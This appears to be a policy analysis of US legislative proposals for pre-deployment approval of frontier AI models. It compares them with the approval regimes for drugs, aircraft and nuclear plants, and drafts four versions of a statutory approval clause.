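In the table, "APA" means the developer would rely on the general rules for reviewing federal agencies, unless the final statute replaced or excluded them.

| Proposal | What triggers review | What officials must find | Who bears the burden | Deadline | If officials do nothing | Who writes the rules | Court review |
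|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romney bill, S. 5616 (lapsed) | Developer's notice before deployment | Insufficiently mitigated weapons or cyber risk | Developer tests; officials must find the risk | 90 days from accepting the notice | Release allowed | Commerce | APA |
| Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938 | Deployment of an advanced system | Nothing about the model | Developer must supply information | No approval decision to make | Release allowed once developer complies | Energy runs the programme | APA |
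| Warner bill | Release of a model with high-risk capabilities | Nothing | Developer must give access | Access 21 days before release | Release allowed after 21 days | Board defines risky capabilities | APA |
| American AI Security Act | First release or substantial modification | No threshold reported; review covers cyber and weapons capabilities | Developer must carry out recommendations | 30 days, plus 30 | Release allowed | Commerce, with the NSA and others | APA |
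| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Emergency only | Imminent catastrophic risk | Government | None for ordinary releases | Release allowed | Commerce | APA |
| Anthropic draft (no text published) | Commerce's request to a judge | Imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Government | Evaluators report such a risk within 72 hours | Release allowed | Not reported | Judge decides first |
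| Senate draft (no text published) | Release of a most advanced model | Model is unsafe | Not settled | Not reported | Release allowed | Not settled | Developer may sue |
| SAFE AI Act (outline only) | Emergency | Serious and immediate danger | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |

No proposal in the table grants approval power without any review criteria. The American AI Security Act has the most serious gap because it appears to list dangers but let officials set the threshold later. The Romney bill also deferred part of its test, but a developer could have released its model if the test was never completed. The Energy Department and Warner bills contain no approval test because they grant no approval power, so their main risk is de facto licensing.

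The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft have the clearest grounds for stopping a model. An emergency power is easier to draft than an approval test because it only needs to describe the worst cases. An approval test has to sort every covered model, including the many that are somewhat risky and very useful.

### Where they stand in Congress

Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026. The House had referred the American AI Security Act to its Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, as Romney's did two years earlier, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

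*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would require more reporting of safety incidents, add audits of AI systems that help build new models, and override only those state AI laws that are less strict. None of the reported changes would require prior approval.

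The November elections also changed the Senate draft's prospects. Thune and Cruz, who were negotiating as majority leader and committee chair, will lose those positions when Democrats take over. The House may create a special panel on AI, but Lau and colleagues note that some incoming committee leaders oppose it because they want to keep their authority over AI.

Support seems to be growing faster for letting the government stop a model than for requiring approval. Lau and colleagues mention a plan from the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, that asks Congress to let the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Gottheimer named national security and critical infrastructure as areas where the next Congress could act early. The Democratic majorities will be large, at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, but both fall short of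 the two-thirds needed to override a veto. President Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces", so a mandatory review law would probably need either his consent or many Republican votes.

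## How would missing criteria change a frontier licensing regime?

Developers and officials would have to work with an approval clause long before a court interpreted it. A clause without criteria would mainly affect how companies test their models and what officials ask of them, and few of those decisions would reach a judge.

### How developers and officials would behave

A developer needs to know what result it is aiming for before it can plan its tests. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, a drug company can find out by meeting the FDA before a clinical trial and agreeing on the trial's design and size. The FDA puts the agreement in writing and cannot change it after testing begins unless the company consents or the official in charge identifies a substantial scientific issue essential to judging the drug. The Director in the sample case could hold a similar meeting, but no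 test result would oblige the Director to approve the model.

The developer might then stop testing too soon, or spend months on tests that do not interest the Director. It might also change what it builds. A Mercatus Center summary of research on drugs approved between 1999 and 2005 reports that companies were less likely to develop drugs for diseases where the FDA took longer to review applications. The research measured delay rather than vagueness, but an AI developer facing both would have a strong reason to build models that fall just outside the definition of a covered model.

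An official who doubts their power to refuse a model may approve every one, as Comptroller Knox thought he had to approve any bank that met the formal requirements. A more confident official may bargain with the developer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes a possible "release gate" at which regulators could ask for more tests, more safeguards or further training if the evidence did not show that a model was acceptably safe. That could work if someone had defined "acceptably safe". Otherwise the regulator could keep asking for changes, and the developer would have no way to show that it had done enough.

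Criteria also help an official resist pressure. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) notes that the June order against Anthropic did not follow a systematic evaluation. Another company had found the jailbreak and alerted administration officials who had not been involved in the earlier safety tests. Sexton asks whether a similar call about OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers about as capable, would have led to a similar order. His evidence for that comparison is thin, since it is a website's ranking of the two models for coding. But if officials had published a test, they could have answered his question with the results.

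A small budget also makes a testing office rely more on what companies tell it about themselves and their rivals, because it can afford fewer tests of its own. Sexton puts the budget of the Commerce Department's testing office at $15 million and wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year.

### Drugs: a test of evidence

Congress listed seven grounds on which the FDA must refuse a new drug, including inadequate safety tests, poor manufacturing, misleading labels and a lack of "substantial evidence" that the drug works. The statute defines substantial evidence as evidence from adequate and well-controlled studies that would let qualified experts fairly conclude that the drug does what its label claims. One such study can be enough if other evidence confirms it. If none of the grounds on safety, effectiveness, manufacturing and patent information applies, the FDA "shall" approve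 the drug.

Even this list leaves a lot to judgment, because the statute does not define "safe" or specify how much benefit justifies a given side effect. But it does establish what kind of evidence counts, and it requires the FDA to refuse a drug if the agency has too little information to decide whether the drug is safe. None of the seven grounds would allow the FDA to refuse a drug because the company had no insurance.

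Congress also expanded the list. It added the effectiveness test in 1962 to a 1938 law about safety, as the Supreme Court explains in *Weinberger v. Hynson*. A legislature can therefore start with the one danger it understands and add other criteria later.

A drug company can appeal an FDA refusal directly to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but it may still wait a long time for approval. After the FDA rejected the drug Cothyrobal without holding a hearing, the D.C. Circuit (1975) set the refusal aside and ordered the agency to hold one, but did not order approval. According to *Edison Pharmaceutical Co., Inc. v. Food and Drug Administration*, a later ruling on the same drug, the FDA's Commissioner then found that the company had shown neither safety nor effectiveness.

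Congress chose a lighter rule for clinical trials. A trial may begin 30 days after the company submits its plans, unless the FDA stops it with a "clinical hold". The FDA must confirm the hold in writing and specify the information it is based on. If the company asks in writing for the hold to end, the FDA must reply with reasons within 30 days. Anthropic complained in June that it had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, and it would have been better off under this procedure.

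### Aircraft: standards the agency writes

Aircraft makers have a stronger claim to approval. The U.S. Code's *Type certificates, production certificates, airworthiness certificates* (2019) provides that the Federal Aviation Administration "shall issue" a certificate for a design that meets its standards. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Issue of type certificate* describes an applicant who shows compliance as "entitled" to one.

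Under *14 C.F.R. Subpart B—Type Certificates*, the FAA writes special conditions for a design with a novel or unusual feature that its existing standards do not adequately cover. The manufacturer then has a test to meet, even though the FAA did not foresee the feature when it wrote its general rules. An AI regulator could do the same for a model with an unexpected ability, as long as it told the developer the conditions before judging the model against them.

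The FAA can also let private parties make some safety findings, but for a critical feature of a large airliner, the U.S. Code forbids this until the agency has reviewed and validated certain assumptions behind the design. Congress could similarly limit private AI evaluators, so that the government would at least have to check the reasoning behind their most important findings.

### Nuclear plants: "adequate protection"

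The nuclear standard is much more open-ended. Under the U.S. Code, the regulator can license a plant only if it finds that the plant will be in accord with "the common defense and security" and will provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public".

In 1966 a Florida power company applied to build two reactors at Turkey Point, south of Miami. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident, argued that the Atomic Energy Commission had to consider whether Cuba might bomb the reactors. The Commission refused to hear the argument. It said that designing a civilian plant to withstand every modern weapon was impractical, that defence was the military's job, and that much of the relevant information was secret.

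The D.C. Circuit upheld the permits in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968). Judge McGowan wrote that Congress had given the Commission a role "virtually unique" in its breadth and "free of close prescription in its charter". He still examined what had worried Congress, and concluded that an applicant had to guard against "his own treachery, negligence, or incapacity" but did not have to make the plant invulnerable to a foreign enemy.

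*Siegel* shows how much a regulator can leave out of a broad safety test. An AI agency that had to ensure "adequate protection" might decide that a developer need not defend its model's weights against a foreign intelligence service, and a court might accept that. The case offers less support for a Director who wants to add a requirement such as insurance. The Atomic Energy Act also combined its open standard with other controls that the sample clause lacks. An independent committee of experts had to report on every power reactor, and Congress set up a joint committee to follow the Commission's work.

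Even a phrase as loose as "adequate protection" can limit what a regulator may consider. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the D.C. Circuit held that the Commission could not consider cost when deciding how much protection was adequate. It could weigh cost only when it sought safety beyond that level. The Union, which won that case, later wanted "objective criteria" for distinguishing adequate protection from extra safety, but the court upheld a revised rule against the group's general challenge in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1989).

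That dispute was about when the agency could order safety changes at plants it had already licensed. Almost everyone disliked the agency's 1970 rule on the subject. The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident thought the rule did not require the agency to consider systematically whether older plants needed improvement. In 1985 the head of the agency's reform task force said that agency staff had ordered changes costing consumers billions of dollars, and that some of these changes might have made plants less safe. A loose standard can evidently allow too little regulation of one plant and too much of another.

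### Delay, cost and safety

Approval can take years even when the review criteria are stated. Castro, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, says that FAA safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the FDA's average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001 as the agency worked to deadlines. Many AI models would be out of date by the end of either agency's review.

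Delays in approval can also lead to deaths. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the example of propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA first approved three years after it became available in Europe. The FDA didn't approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. Experts cited in the article estimate that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. A fair account would also count the people whom slow reviews protected from bad drugs.

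Deadlines may also make approvals less safe. MM+M, a trade magazine, reported on a 2008 study which found that serious safety problems later appeared in 14 percent of 97 drugs the FDA had approved in the last two months before a deadline, compared with 3 percent of 216 other drugs. The FDA responded with its own figures, which showed no statistically significant difference, but the researchers rechecked their data and stood by the result (CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*).

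*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) again found that FDA decisions piled up just before deadlines. *Time Enough for Safety* (Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli) disputed that study's safety findings. But officials may rush even without a formal deadline. NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020) reports that about 20 percent of drug approvals came in a surge before the December holidays, and that these drugs were linked to more hospitalizations and deaths than others.

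All these figures come from agencies with stated tests, so they measure the effects of approval and of deadlines but do not isolate the effect of missing criteria. Bank charters come closer to isolating it. The Comptroller's approval rate was much lower in 1926 than in the previous eight years, without any new statutory test to explain the change. The same application could have had very different chances in the two periods.

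### The case for leaving the test open

The best argument for open discretion is that nobody knows enough to write a good test. Carpenter and Ezell give several reasons why drug-style approval fits frontier AI poorly. The regulated product is hard to define, since a developer can change a model or connect it to new tools. People cannot reliably estimate the probability of many possible harms. Those harms may also spread from one user or system to others. Finally, different companies may train a model, adapt it and sell the finished service.

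Newer work describes similar difficulties. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that developers can release a model in many ways and that its later effects are uncertain. *Certified Safe* (2024), which supports approval before large training runs and again before deployment, identifies five main challenges, one of which is defining when a model is ready for deployment. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, warns that governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early.

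Fixed numbers also become outdated. Belfield notes that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and that a run 10,000 times larger might be possible by 2030. A threshold that covers only exceptional models one year may cover ordinary ones a few years later. In his message proposing the 1954 nuclear law, President Eisenhower made the same point about a new industry, warning that it would be "unwise to try to anticipate by law all of the many problems".

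Developers can also game published tests. A developer that knows which questions the government will ask can train its model to answer them safely while leaving similar dangers in place. An official with open discretion can change the questions or refuse a model whose results look suspiciously good.

These arguments are stronger against detailed statutory thresholds than against criteria in general. Congress can name the danger and the finding an official must make, and leave the tests to regulations, as it did for aircraft. Like school examiners, the agency can keep the exact test questions secret but publish what they measure and what kind of result would lead to a refusal.

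If scientists cannot say how safe a model is, the Director cannot know either, and open discretion only lets the Director guess without explaining why. Rather than recommend open discretion, Carpenter and Ezell want governments to learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better testing methods. California's law takes that approach by making developers disclose their safety practices, so that lawmakers have more evidence later. Except in emergencies, science that is too immature to support any criteria is probably too immature to support a veto.

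Mark says an AI approval scheme would "necessarily" be more flexible than the older ones, which seems too optimistic. Flexibility depends on how Congress writes the statute, how quickly the agency can change its rules and whether it has enough staff to do so.

People who disagree about licensing mostly agree that officials should not make up the standard as they go. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI, an advocacy group that wants mandatory standards, calls for a clearly defined procedure for stopping a release and for penalties that do not depend on "political whims". The Cato Institute considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed but still wants Congress to set clear limits on which risks officials may act on. However, supporters of a stated test do not always supply one. Sexton wants evaluators to answer "Is this model safe to release?", which would leave a developer almost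 as unsure of the standard as the sample clause does.

### Four versions of the sample clause

The same application can produce very different results depending on how Congress drafts the clause. In each version below, the Director refuses the sample developer's model for lack of insurance.

#### Bare approval

> "No person shall deploy a covered model without the approval of the Director."

A court would probably overturn this refusal but leave the Director free to refuse the model for another reason, so a developer in a hurry would probably buy the insurance.

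#### A stated risk test

> "The Director shall approve a covered model unless the Director finds that releasing it, with the safeguards the developer proposes, would materially increase the risk of an event killing more than 50 people."

The refusal would now be plainly unlawful, because the Director has not made the one finding that allows it. The Director might argue that insured companies are more careful, but would have to connect that to this model and the risk of mass deaths. If the Director had already conceded that the model posed no such risk, a court could order approval, as one did for Ethyl's fuel additive. Otherwise, the Director would decide again, but on a single question. The developer could prepare for that question from the start, although it might still disagree with the Director about what "materially" means.

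#### A purpose and a deadline for rules

> "No person shall deploy a covered model without the approval of the Director, who shall use this power to prevent mass casualties. Within 180 days, the Director shall issue regulations stating the tests a covered model must pass."

Before the Director issued the regulations, the developer would argue that insurance pays victims but does not prevent casualties. A court would probably agree and order a new decision. If the Director missed the deadline for the regulations, the court could order the Director to issue them but could not write them itself.

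Once the regulations existed, the Director would have to follow them. If they did not mention insurance, the refusal would fail. If they required it, the developer could challenge the rule, perhaps before it had finished building the model. The Director would then have to defend the requirement with evidence from the rulemaking. Other developers could also comment on the rule, whereas they might never hear of a demand the Director made in private.

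#### A checklist with deemed approval

> "The Director shall approve a covered model if it has passed the tests in Schedule A and the developer protects its weights as Schedule B requires. If the Director does not refuse an application within 60 days, the model is approved."

This version is the best for the developer. If it met both schedules, the Director would have a ministerial duty to approve the model, and a court could order approval. The 60-day limit would not help here, because the Director refused in time.

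#### A danger nobody listed

The versions rank differently if the Director has a good reason to refuse. Suppose a government scientist discovers that the model can design a new toxin that no existing test covers. Under the bare clause, the Director could refuse the model that day. The risk test would allow the same refusal if the evidence showed that the toxin could kill enough people. Under the version with regulations, the Director might have to amend the regulations first, unless they allowed special conditions like the FAA's. Under the checklist, the Director would have to approve the model.

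The risk test handles both applications best. It prevents the insurance refusal and permits the toxin refusal, though it would not let the Director stop a model that might cause enormous financial losses without killing anyone. Congress could add that danger to the test. It could also require regulations explaining what counts as a material increase, so that developers would not have to infer this from repeated refusals.

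### Trade-offs in the drafting

The burden of proof may matter more than the wording of the legal standard. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was considering whether models should be "proven safe" before release. If developers had to prove that nothing could go wrong, a regulator could refuse almost any model. The nuclear regulator rejected such an "unattainable guarantee of risk-free operation" in a passage that the D.C. Circuit (1975) quoted. But if the government had to prove danger on its own, a developer could benefit from testing too little. Congress could divide the burden by requiring the developer to supply reliable test results and the Director to show that those results indicate a serious danger.

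Interim standards can cover the period before an agency finishes its rules. A related approach in nuclear law is staged approval. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* let the Atomic Energy Commission grant a provisional construction permit on reasonable assurance that a safe plant was possible, and postpone the definitive safety finding until the company sought to operate the plant. An AI regulator could similarly let a developer serve a limited group of customers while it collected evidence for a wider release. This temporary restriction could continue indefinitely, so the statute would need to specify what evidence would end it.

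Some details of a test may have to stay secret. Sexton wants intelligence agencies to contribute classified information, and publishing exactly how a model could help build a weapon would be dangerous. The statute could state the general test and leave those details to a classified annex, but developers could not design a model to meet a threshold they were not allowed to see. Giving a few of their employees security clearances would help, though large companies would find that easier than small ones. Judges would also need access to the annex, because otherwise the government could defend any refusal by citing it.

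Written reasons take little effort and would help both the developer and the court. The rule for clinical holds is a good template because it requires the specific information behind a decision, not just a general conclusion. If the reasons described a working jailbreak, the Director could give them to the developer in confidence and publish a shorter version. Officials might respond with vague reasons that could fit any model, but that is harder to do when the statute requires a particular finding.

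Expedited review could resolve a developer's appeal soon enough for a victory to be useful. Congress could send cases directly to an appeals court, as it does for drugs, and set a deadline for the decision. However, judges who have only a few weeks to study a technical record may defer more to the agency. An appeal also does not suspend the refusal of a drug unless the court orders a suspension, and a court would be reluctant to let a developer release a possibly dangerous model while the case was pending. If the developer published the weights and the government then won, nobody could recall them.

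An expiry date favours the developer when it applies to a refusal and the regulator when it applies to an approval. Sexton wants decisions to block a model to be temporary and reversible where possible. If a refusal lapsed after 60 days, the Director would have to renew it with current evidence. If an approval lapsed, the developer would have to keep applying for renewal. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for chips that can check whether their user has a licence, points out that an authority can effectively revoke a time-limited licence by declining to renew it. A Director with no renewal criteria could therefore withdraw a widely used model without having to justify a revocation.
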